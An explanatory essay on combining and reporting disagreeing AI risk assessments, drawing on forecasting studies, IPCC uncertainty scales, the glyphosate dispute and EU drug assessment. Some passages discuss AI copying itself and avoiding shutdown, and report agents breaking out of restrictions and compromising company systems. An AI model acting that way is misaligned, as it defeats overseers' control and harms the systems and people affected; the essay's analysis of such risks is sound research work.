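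In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised expected harm above the level without AI. An AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise it much further. All four inputs contributed, in proportions that varied between scenarios. The best model at the time solved 55% of Cybench, and the best models now solve about 93%, so they are already close to solving every task in that benchmark. Murray and colleagues publish their exact figures so that others can say where they disagree, but advise against basing decisions on them.

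The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the inputs are multiplied, and the experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times Claude's. A few very high estimates also pulled the experts' mean above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, which someone who saw only the mean would not know.

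Murray and colleagues combined the experts' estimates in a way that preserves such differences. Their simulation picks one expert at random, draws every input from that expert's estimates, calculates the harm, and repeats the process many times. With the ransomware table above, this would give $10 million half the time and $120 million the other half, so the disagreement stays visible. Averaging each input first would give about $42 million, which neither the company nor the institute believes.

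### Problems that risk modelers haven't solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the weaknesses of such models. Murray co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from people who build these models.

One problem is that inputs depend on one another. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Suppose Larch has a 50% chance of mastering each step. Its chance of mastering both is 25% if the steps are independent, but 50% if the same underlying skill decides both. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. But a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most modelers assume independence. Jackson and colleagues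 see the growing number of pairs as a reason to keep models small, because estimating every relationship could add more uncertainty than it removes.

Modelers also choose which scenarios to include, and nobody can list them all. The workshop's participants suspected that many current risk models therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help a government decide which attack to defend against first, but it can't show that an AI model is safe to release. Most risk models also assume that defenses stay fixed, although defenders and attackers respond to each other.

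The hardest problem is checking the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but no AI catastrophe has occurred, and the purpose of the models is to prevent one. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging several models with different structures, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters give more weight to the models that have predicted best, and AI risk models have almost no track record. If the models are weighted equally instead, a bad one counts as much as a good one.

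Some decisions don't require an accurate estimate of total damage. Two models might produce estimates of $10 million and $120 million in annual damage, yet in both, screening users prevents more damage than stricter refusals do. Someone could use that agreement to choose between the two safeguards, but not to decide whether the risk is low enough for release.

### Averaging 0.1% and 10%

Often assessors give only a probability, with no inputs to compare. Suppose one puts the chance that Larch contributes to a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. Two common rules for pooling them give very different results:

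| Rule | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.1% + 10%) / 2 | 5.05% |
| Geometric mean of odds | √(1/999 × 1/9) = 0.0105, converted back to a probability | 1.04% |

The plain average makes sense for someone who thinks one assessor is right but has no idea which. An insurer in that position should charge for a risk of about 5%, because the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or close to zero. The geometric mean makes more sense if both assessors are judging the same evidence with random errors, so that one estimate is several times too low and the other several times too high.

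The two rules also respond differently to extreme opinions. If the first assessor lowers the estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the plain average barely moves, but the geometric mean falls tenfold to about 0.1%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates were. If the second assessor instead goes from 10% to 50%, the plain average rises to 25% and the geometric mean only to 3%. With the original estimates and a threshold of 2%, the choice of rule decides the outcome, so anyone who must pool should choose the rule before seeing the estimates.

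Neither pooled figure shows that the assessors disagree by a factor of 100. Two assessors who both said 1% would also produce a pooled estimate of 1%. When assessors disagree this much, at least one is badly wrong, and finding out which could change the decision. A report should give the original estimates beside any pooled one.

Reporting only a typical forecaster's uncertainty can make experts seem much surer, as a group, than they are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) divided the variation in experts' forecasts about AI into each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people, and each accounted for roughly half.

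### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooling can also create false confidence. A regulator might think there is a 10% chance that Larch is dangerous, and then two assessors report that it is. Each report is four times as likely if Larch is dangerous as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/9 × 4 × 4, which is a probability of 64%. But if both assessors relied entirely on the same benchmark, the second report adds no evidence, and the probability is 31%.

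Most assessors overlap only in part. If the errors of *k* equally accurate assessors have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as good as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent assessors. With a correlation of 0.5, five assessors are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than two. A sixth assessor who uses the usual benchmarks would therefore improve the average less than one who tries something new.

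OpenAI supplied some of the scores behind METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol, so treating the OpenAI and METR assessments as separate votes would count those scores twice. All nine scenarios in Murray and colleagues' risk models use the same two benchmarks, and a single language model supplied the estimates for eight of the scenarios. The finding of higher risk in seven of the nine is therefore much weaker evidence than seven separate confirmations would be. Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, because language models used in this way are estimating the danger of systems like themselves.

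A reconciler can avoid double counting by tracing each judgment back to its evidence, counting shared evidence once, and asking what each assessor added. Cooke and Wielicki (2018) warn in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity* that common statistical shortcuts easily mislead people who combine different kinds of evidence. They instead use a Bayesian network, a map of how quantities depend on one another, with a probability attached to each link.

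### An experiment in resolving disagreement

Opponents can try to find out why they disagree instead of averaging their views. In an *adversarial collaboration*, they work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one on AI that the Forecasting Research Institute organized in April and May 2023.

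"Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

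Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. They debated online and in moderated one-to-one calls, in which each had to summarize the other's views. Their views barely converged:

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
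| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' forecasts still didn't overlap at the end. The most worried skeptic was at 2%, and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited governments' and the public's response to AI. The plain average of the two final medians is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. Hardly anyone in either group would have accepted 10% without a large change of mind, and 1.7% is at the edge of both groups' forecasts.

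Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The participants and organizers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change people's forecasts. They turned the most promising into questions and scored each by how much the answer should change a person's view, accounting for how likely that person thought each answer was.

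One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and would have raised their forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Several popular topics did worse. Faster economic growth by 2030 or compulsory testing of AI models would not have changed the forecast of the median member of either group.

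Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, since that alone would make the risk more than 0.1%. Skeptics' expected updates must therefore be small, even if some unlikely events would alarm them.

The table suggests that the timescale and the choice of outcome matter more. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they gave similar chances of severe harm over 1,000 years. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would develop goals that threatened humans, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different assumptions about the world. Skeptics thought it usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species.

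These were only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, and they didn't forecast what would happen if several cruxes came true together. Still, the small change in their views is not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers classed as "complicated". Many in this last group had learned when each side's theory holds, which is useful even if nobody changes sides.

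Track records don't yet show which side deserves more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term forecasts from a 2022 tournament and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Accuracy over three years may also be a poor guide to accuracy over 80 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer surveys cover less extreme events and specify how fast AI develops. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. So superforecasters, who made up most of the skeptics in the earlier project, are if anything more worried than experts about harm on this scale.

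The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Conditional forecasts like these help show what experts disagree about. If these were the only two scenarios, an expert who accepted both estimates and was 90% sure of slow progress would put the overall risk at 2.8%, while one who accepted them but was 90% sure of rapid progress would put it at 9.2%. They would disagree only about the speed of progress, and by 2030 they would know who had been right.

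### How climate scientists narrowed a range

Research on *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, shows that combining evidence can work very well. A 1979 report put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and in 2013 the IPCC gave the same range, with at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues narrowed the 66% range to between 2.6 and 3.9°C, less than half as wide, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020). When they varied their assumptions, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

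The researchers used three lines of evidence: the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming, such as changes in clouds; temperature records since the 19th century; and traces of ancient climates. A climate sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three. The strongest evidence against a value above 4.5°C came from the last ice age, when a sensitivity that high would have made the Earth cool more than it did.

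First, Sherwood and colleagues made sure that all the evidence concerned the same quantity. Earlier studies had used different or vague definitions of climate sensitivity, which produced apparent conflicts. The team chose a single definition, based on how the climate would respond in the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and worked out what each line of evidence implied about sensitivity defined that way.

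The lines of evidence were also largely independent. An error in reconstructing ice-age temperatures has little to do with an error in observing clouds today. Combining three equally precise estimates reduces the standard error by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 18% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Sherwood and colleagues had used climate models to help interpret all three lines, so they looked for errors that could affect more than one line and tested how much these would change the result.

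Finally, they tried not to overstate the precision of any one line of evidence. Their method multiplies together the support that each line gives to a possible value, so if one line wrongly gives almost no support to values above 4°C, the others can do little to correct it. They therefore allowed for unexpected errors and checked the effect of dropping a whole line of evidence. The range narrowed because the three lines agreed after these precautions. If the lines had supported different values, the right response would have been to look for a mistake before combining them.

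Evidence about AI risk rarely meets these conditions. Benchmarks, trials with novices and records of attacks usually concern different steps on the way to harm, so they belong in different parts of a risk model and can't all narrow the same estimate. The speed-up of research inside an AI company is a more promising case, because assessors can study it through staff surveys, timed experiments and the trend in model capabilities, which are likely to go wrong in different ways. Assessors would have to convert all three to one quantity, such as the rate of progress, before combining them.

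## Stating a joint judgment and recording dissent

After assessors compare their evidence, they have to write down what they jointly believe. Almost any assessor would agree with the statement "open-weight models could pose a serious cyber risk", because "could" fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 60%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarizes climate research for governments, developed a vocabulary to prevent this kind of empty agreement.

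### The two IPCC scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, the first of which is for *confidence* that a finding is valid. Lead authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this choice, but more evidence and more agreement should mean more confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, lead authors report only those two ratings.

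The second scale is for *likelihood*, and ties words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Under the guidance, authors should use the likelihood scale only when they have at least high confidence in a probability. If they can give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, they should preferably use the numbers instead of the words. Whichever scale they use, they must also write a *traceable account* explaining what evidence they used and how it led to the finding.

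The dispute over Larch shows why the two scales have to stay separate. If attacks happen independently at a steady rate, the company's estimate of one extra hospital attack every two years gives a 39% chance of at least one in the coming year, and the institute's estimate of five a year gives 99%. On the IPCC scale, the company should say "about as likely as not" and the institute "virtually certain". A joint statement based on the average, 69%, would say "likely", which neither side would have chosen.

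The statement would be different under the IPCC's rules. The two should say that the evidence about what gangs lack is limited and that agreement is low, then give both estimates and the reason for each. They could still assign high confidence to a narrower finding, for example that Larch solves about 40% of the practice break-ins on the first try.

Assessors can also easily mistake "medium confidence" for a probability of 50%, or use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. "Unlikely" covers any probability up to one in three, which is far too broad a range for a catastrophe. An assessor can always reach high confidence by making the claim vague enough, as in "AI may affect the security of hospitals". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against findings so general that they lose their meaning.

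### How readers understand the words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. They read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. Two more groups saw numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". One of these groups saw the IPCC's ranges, and the other saw narrower ones.

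When the text gave no numbers, 53% of readers' estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions, nearly always because readers took the terms to be less extreme than the IPCC intended. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table of definitions helped only slightly. When readers gave a lowest and a highest value for each term, 13% of these ranges fitted the definitions without the table and 19% with it. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the definitions to 41%.

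The figures for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may exaggerate the problem. To get enough sentences with these terms, the researchers reworded four, which produced double negatives such as "it is very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue". Some people may have misread the sentence rather than the term. The rewording can't explain the result for "very likely", because those sentences came unaltered from the report.

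A larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC did. Fordham University reports that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Even with the numbers in front of them, only about 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu told them that some respondents' opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers.

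Budescu also wants the IPCC to redraw its categories to fit ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues applied boundaries derived from American readers to British and Australian readers, about 40% of interpretations matched, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions. If the IPCC made this change, "very likely" would mean something different in new reports than in old ones. AI assessors have no shared scale yet, so they could adopt better boundaries without creating that inconsistency. Either way, they should print the number beside the word every time.

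Giving a numerical probability doesn't help if the event is vague. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers of a sentence about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents may disagree about what counts as large, as well as about the probability. "Meaningful uplift" has the same problem, which a more specific phrase such as "at least twice the success rate of people with web search" avoids.

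### How authors use the words

The IPCC's three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts, and ways to limit climate change, have also used the scales inconsistently. According to IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), in the 2007 report the first group mostly used likelihood, the second combined confidence and likelihood, and the third used only evidence and agreement. The first two sometimes interpreted the same scales differently. A reader who compared "likely" in one volume with "high confidence" in another could not tell which finding was firmer.

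Some of this was because the natural and social sciences use very different kinds of information, as the IPCC's guidance for the 2007 report acknowledged. But a 2010 outside review by the InterAcademy Council found that authors had assigned high confidence to vague statements with little evidence behind them, and the new guidance was partly a response to that review.

Teams assessing AI risk could easily end up using different scales. A cyber team with hundreds of test runs will want to give probabilities, while a team studying loss of control will have mostly arguments and a few incidents. The teams can use different scales as long as each finding is also rated for evidence and agreement, so that readers can compare the findings.

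### Does consensus mute the extremes?

A group that has to agree on every sentence may leave out what it can't agree on. Critics of the IPCC often cite its 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. The range excluded rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC thought the science was too poor to estimate them. The previous report, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimeters by 2100. Someone who compared only the numbers would have concluded that the worst case had become less bad, although scientists had become more worried about the ice.

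The IPCC stated the omission beside the range. It added that the upper end would be 10 to 20 centimeters higher if ice flow increased in proportion to warming, and that larger values were possible. But a caveat is easily lost when people quote a range, and many coastal planners came to see 59 centimeters as the maximum. Budescu and colleagues cite *The Limits of Consensus*, an article from the same year by Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors, which called on the IPCC to pay less attention to consensus and more to uncertainty about the structure of its models.

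The 2010 guidance took up part of this criticism. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report the tails of a distribution, because improbable outcomes can still matter a great deal if they are severe or irreversible. They also advise authors to write down individual estimates before the discussion starts, to keep the group from becoming overconfident in a shared view.

Later reports described the extreme outcomes in a separate sentence. In 2013 the IPCC included ice flow in its range and added that only a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level far above that range. The 2021 report gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100 if emissions are very high. It adds that a rise approaching two meters can't be ruled out, and labels this as low confidence. A planner can use the likely range to choose the height of a beach path and the two-meter figure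 to site a nuclear power station.

This solution has a drawback, because a newspaper can quote "two meters" and drop "low confidence" as easily as it dropped the caveat in 2007. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and ask authors to explain why they include them. AI assessors would do well to follow both rules. Suppose they agree that Larch will probably cause between zero and five extra attacks a year, but some of them fear an attack that disables every hospital in a region. They should give that possibility its own entry and include the reasoning behind it. The range would be useless if they widened it to cover such an attack, and they would repeat the mistake of 2007 by leaving the attack out.

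### A duty to explain conflicting opinions

The IPCC's methods are for people writing one report together, while European food law deals with organizations that have already published conflicting opinions. Regulation 178/2002 created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and Article 30 requires it to look out early for potential conflicts with other scientific bodies. When EFSA finds one, it has to contact the other body, make sure that both have all the relevant information, and identify the contentious points. If a substantive conflict remains and the other body belongs to the EU or a member state, the two must work together either to resolve it or to publish a joint document that clarifies the contentious issues and identifies the uncertainties in the data.

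The rule doesn't force anyone to agree, or say whose opinion prevails. It only removes the option of ignoring the other side.

The rule's strictest part did not apply to the best-known conflict since then. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. EFSA had to contact IARC and share information, but because IARC is neither an EU nor a national body, the two did not have to write a joint document. They never wrote one, and each defended its own conclusion.

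People often explain the split by saying that IARC assesses *hazard* (whether something can cause cancer at all) while EFSA assesses *risk* (whether it will at realistic doses). This is true of their work in general, but EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard. The differences that mattered were more specific:

| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | Published or otherwise public | Also companies' unpublished studies |
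| Products | Glyphosate and the weedkillers that contain it | Mainly glyphosate alone |
| Evidence in humans | "Limited" | "Very limited" |
| Evidence in animals | "Sufficient" | No evidence of carcinogenicity |
| Damage to DNA | Strong evidence, partly from whole products | Unlikely for glyphosate alone |

The second row explains part of the disagreement about DNA. Weedkillers contain other chemicals that help glyphosate enter the plant, and these can be toxic themselves. A study that finds damage from a whole product is relevant to IARC's question, but doesn't show that glyphosate caused the damage. EU law leaves the assessment of individual products to the member states, so EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself.

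IARC and EFSA disagreed about the animal evidence partly because they emphasized different statistical tests. In one study, researchers fed male mice no glyphosate or one of three doses, with 50 mice in each group. Four mice developed a cancer of the blood vessels, all in the highest-dose group. IARC used a *trend test*, which checks whether tumors become more common as the dose rises. If four tumors were scattered at random among the 200 mice, all four would land in the highest-dose group only about once in 280 times. EFSA gave more weight to *pairwise comparisons* between each dose and the control group. Among the 100 mice in the highest-dose and control groups, all four tumors would land in the highest-dose group by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff.

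Both calculations are correct. The trend test uses more of the data, so it is better at detecting a real effect. EFSA replied that the increases were inconsistent between studies, appeared only at very high doses, and were often within the range seen in untreated mice from earlier experiments. Researchers who check many kinds of tumor in many studies can also expect some chance results. With 100 independent checks, the chance of at least one result as extreme as one in 280 is about 30%.

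In a joint document, the two could therefore have agreed on which studies each had used, analyzed the same data with both tests, and given separate conclusions for glyphosate and for the products. They would probably still have disagreed about how much weight to give an isolated trend. Better evidence from human studies could have narrowed their disagreement. In 2018, an American study of more than 54,000 licensed pesticide users found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that had concerned IARC most.

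In EFSA's own process, all but one of the experts from the member states supported its conclusion. Reporting the dissent is more informative than announcing a consensus, because readers can look up the dissenter's reasons.

### How two international AI reports express uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has no equivalent of the IPCC's scales. The 2025 edition, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, said that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The 2026 edition likewise reports disagreement about this danger without giving a probability, although it also lists gaps in the evidence. Readers learn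 the range of opinion, but not how many experts hold each view or what probabilities they have in mind.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Its first report (2026) describes the content as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This wording protects the members, but a reader can't tell whether one or 15 of them rejected a given finding. The report doesn't rate its evidence or use a likelihood scale. It lists subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and the danger that people outside governments will use it to make biological weapons.

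The panel handles disagreement best in economics. It reports that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of ten, gives the figures, and states the forecasters' assumptions. It also cites a survey in which most of the disagreement remained even when experts considered the same scenario for AI progress. The experts disagreed mainly about how labor markets would absorb AI, not about how good it would become. A policymaker can use this to decide what to study next.

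The panel gives much less detail on loss of control. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke out of their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. The panel writes, as quoted in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), that some experts consider outcomes such as human extinction "plausible", while others dismiss them as "highly unlikely". But someone who puts the chance at 3% could accept both descriptions. The panel adds that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists.

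Declining to give a number is defensible. Under the IPCC's guidance, when a process is poorly understood, authors should not assign a confidence level but should explain what the outcome depends on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly does this. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel also says that it doesn't treat uncertainty about severe loss of control as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It could also have rated the evidence and agreement for each condition.

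Those ratings would have shown where its critics disagree. Tucker and colleagues accept that the incident happened but reject the first condition because, in their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would call it corporate misbehavior and deal with it through liability.

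The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a company can be liable for an accident whether or not its agents had misaligned goals. Researchers could narrow the remaining disagreement with experiments that give the same agents a legitimate way to finish the task and clear, enforced rules. If the agents still broke out, that would support the panel's interpretation, and if they stopped, it would support Tucker and colleagues' interpretation.

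The two international reports aren't independent where they agree. Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel behind the other, and the panel cites the first report for several of its main points, including the warning that evidence about AI may arrive too late to act on.

### A model joint statement on open-weight models

CAISI and AISI have published enough about the cyber ability of open-weight models to support a joint statement. The draft below is an illustration, and neither institute has endorsed it. It covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, uses results published by the end of October 2026, and would lapse when someone releases a clearly stronger open-weight model.

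The first part records what the institutes could agree on:

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were each less capable of cyberattacks than the best closed models of the time | Robust: both institutes, several kinds of test | High | Very high confidence |
| GLM-5.3 is much better than GLM-5.2 at developing attack code | Medium: tests by Japan's institute and by the developer | High | High confidence |
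| Kimi K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network once an attacker has access | Limited: one success in ten simulated attacks | High | Medium confidence |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it | – | – | Fact |

The last row has no ratings because the IPCC's guidance allows authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. The UN panel makes much the same finding about open-weight models, and no assessor disputes it.

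The second part records the differences:

| Difference | Reason | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro trails by about eight months (CAISI) or five (AISI, narrow tasks) | Mostly scope: CAISI's figure covers all abilities, AISI's only cyber | Both institutes run the same cyber tests on V4 Pro |
| GLM-5.2 scores 21.4% or 24.4% on ExploitBench | Probably the scoring rule | CAISI scores its July runs under both rules |
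| Short tasks make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than long simulated attacks do | Long attacks also require planning and persistence, and few simulations exist | More simulations, and a comparison with real attacks |
| How many extra attacks will follow | Nobody has measured how much these models help real attackers | A trial with novices, and police records of the models that attackers used |

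Only the first two rows could be settled within weeks. The fourth row needs another entry for the extreme case: "An unskilled group might use an open-weight model to cause damage on a national scale. Evidence is limited and agreement is low, so we assign no confidence level. We mention the possibility because nobody could withdraw the model afterwards."

The third part is for dissent. Suppose the statement also predicts that by the end of 2027 an open-weight model will match the best closed models of December 2026 on these cyber tests. One signatory calls this likely (75–90%), because Chinese models have trailed American ones by only four to 14 months since 2023. The other disagrees. Its entry should give a number, a reason and an observation that would change its mind:

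"We put the chance at 40–55%. Past lags don't show whether developers of open-weight models can repeat the recent jumps in closed models, and some developers may stop publishing their best models. We would raise our estimate above 66% if independent testers found by June 2027 that an open-weight model had completed the 32-step network attack in at least six of ten attempts, as Mythos Preview did."

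## Who could do the reconciling, and under what rules

Whoever writes a joint statement has to collect the records, question the assessors and decide what counts as a dissent, and each of these jobs brings some influence over the result. Two institutes can manage this between themselves for a single open-weight model, but ten institutes, several developers and a growing number of outside evaluators need an organization with rules. Such organizations already exist in climate science and European drug assessment, built on very different principles.

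### The IPCC: scientists write, governments approve

The IPCC assesses published studies for its 195 member governments and does no research of its own. The governments agree on the outline of each report before work begins. Governments and observer organizations nominate experts, and an elected bureau of scientists chooses the authors. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 studies and dealt with about 78,000 comments.

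Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for a week or two, and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The meeting works by consensus, so any delegation can hold up a sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that the full report doesn't support. Governments accept the much longer chapters as a whole, without editing them. If the meeting can't reach consensus, a government can ask to have its differing view recorded.

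Governments can't easily disown findings produced by this procedure, since they approved every sentence of the summary. But the procedure is slow, with an IPCC cycle taking six to seven years, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized.

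Approval can also leave readers with less information. In April 2014, delegates in Berlin removed charts from a summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income, and some governments feared this would affect climate negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

### EU drug assessment: shared evidence, separate decisions

National health agencies used to review the same trials separately and often gave different advice. In *Using Effectiveness and Cost-effectiveness to Make Drug Coverage Decisions* (2009), Clement and colleagues compared the agencies of Britain, Australia and Canada, of which only Britain was then in the EU. Britain's agency recommended 87% of the drugs it considered, Australia's 54% and Canada's 50%. These rates show how much a drug's chances of being recommended could depend on where its maker applied, but not how often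 the agencies disagreed about the same drug, because each considered a different set.

The joint assessments that began in January 2025 cover cancer drugs and new cell and gene therapies. They extend to some high-risk medical devices from June 2026, drugs for rare diseases from January 2028, and all remaining new medicines by 2030 (Malmenas, 2026, *Countdown to JCA*).

Two national agencies write each joint report, one as assessor and the other as co-assessor. According to Citeline's *HTA Regulation*, EU guidance tells them to describe the evidence without reaching definitive conclusions or interfering with national decisions. Suppose a joint report finds that a €40,000 drug extends life by six months on average, which works out to €80,000 per year of life. Two countries could then disagree only about whether the drug is worth its price. A country willing to pay €100,000 for a year of life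 would buy it, while one willing to pay €50,000 would refuse or ask for a discount.

If the states can't agree on the science, the regulation requires the report to include the divergent opinions and the scientific grounds for them. A dissenting state therefore can't block the report and has no need to weaken it.

| | IPCC | EU joint clinical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published studies | Published studies and the developer's own file |
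| Who sets the questions | Governments jointly approve an outline | Each state lists the comparisons it needs |
| Who writes | Hundreds of scientists | Two national agencies |
| Who approves | All governments, line by line for the summary | A group of all member states |
| Dissent | A government can have its view recorded | Divergent opinions go into the report, with reasons |
| Time | Six to seven years per cycle | Within 30 days of a drug's authorization |
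| What governments still decide | Climate policy | Value, price and payment |

The first joint report, on the brain tumor drug tovorafenib, met its deadline. The drug received a conditional authorization on April 20, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Conditional drug approval marks pivotal moment in new EU health assessments*. According to *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation* (2026), from Ireland's National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics, the states approved the report ten days later, with Ireland as assessor and Germany as co-assessor. The European Commission's procedural check took another 40 days, so the public didn't see the report until June 9.

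The work has spread quickly among countries. Barbuto counted 15 member states that had served as assessor or co-assessor by the end of June. By December 1, the Commission had published six reports, the latest on a treatment for ovarian cancer, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias* (2026).

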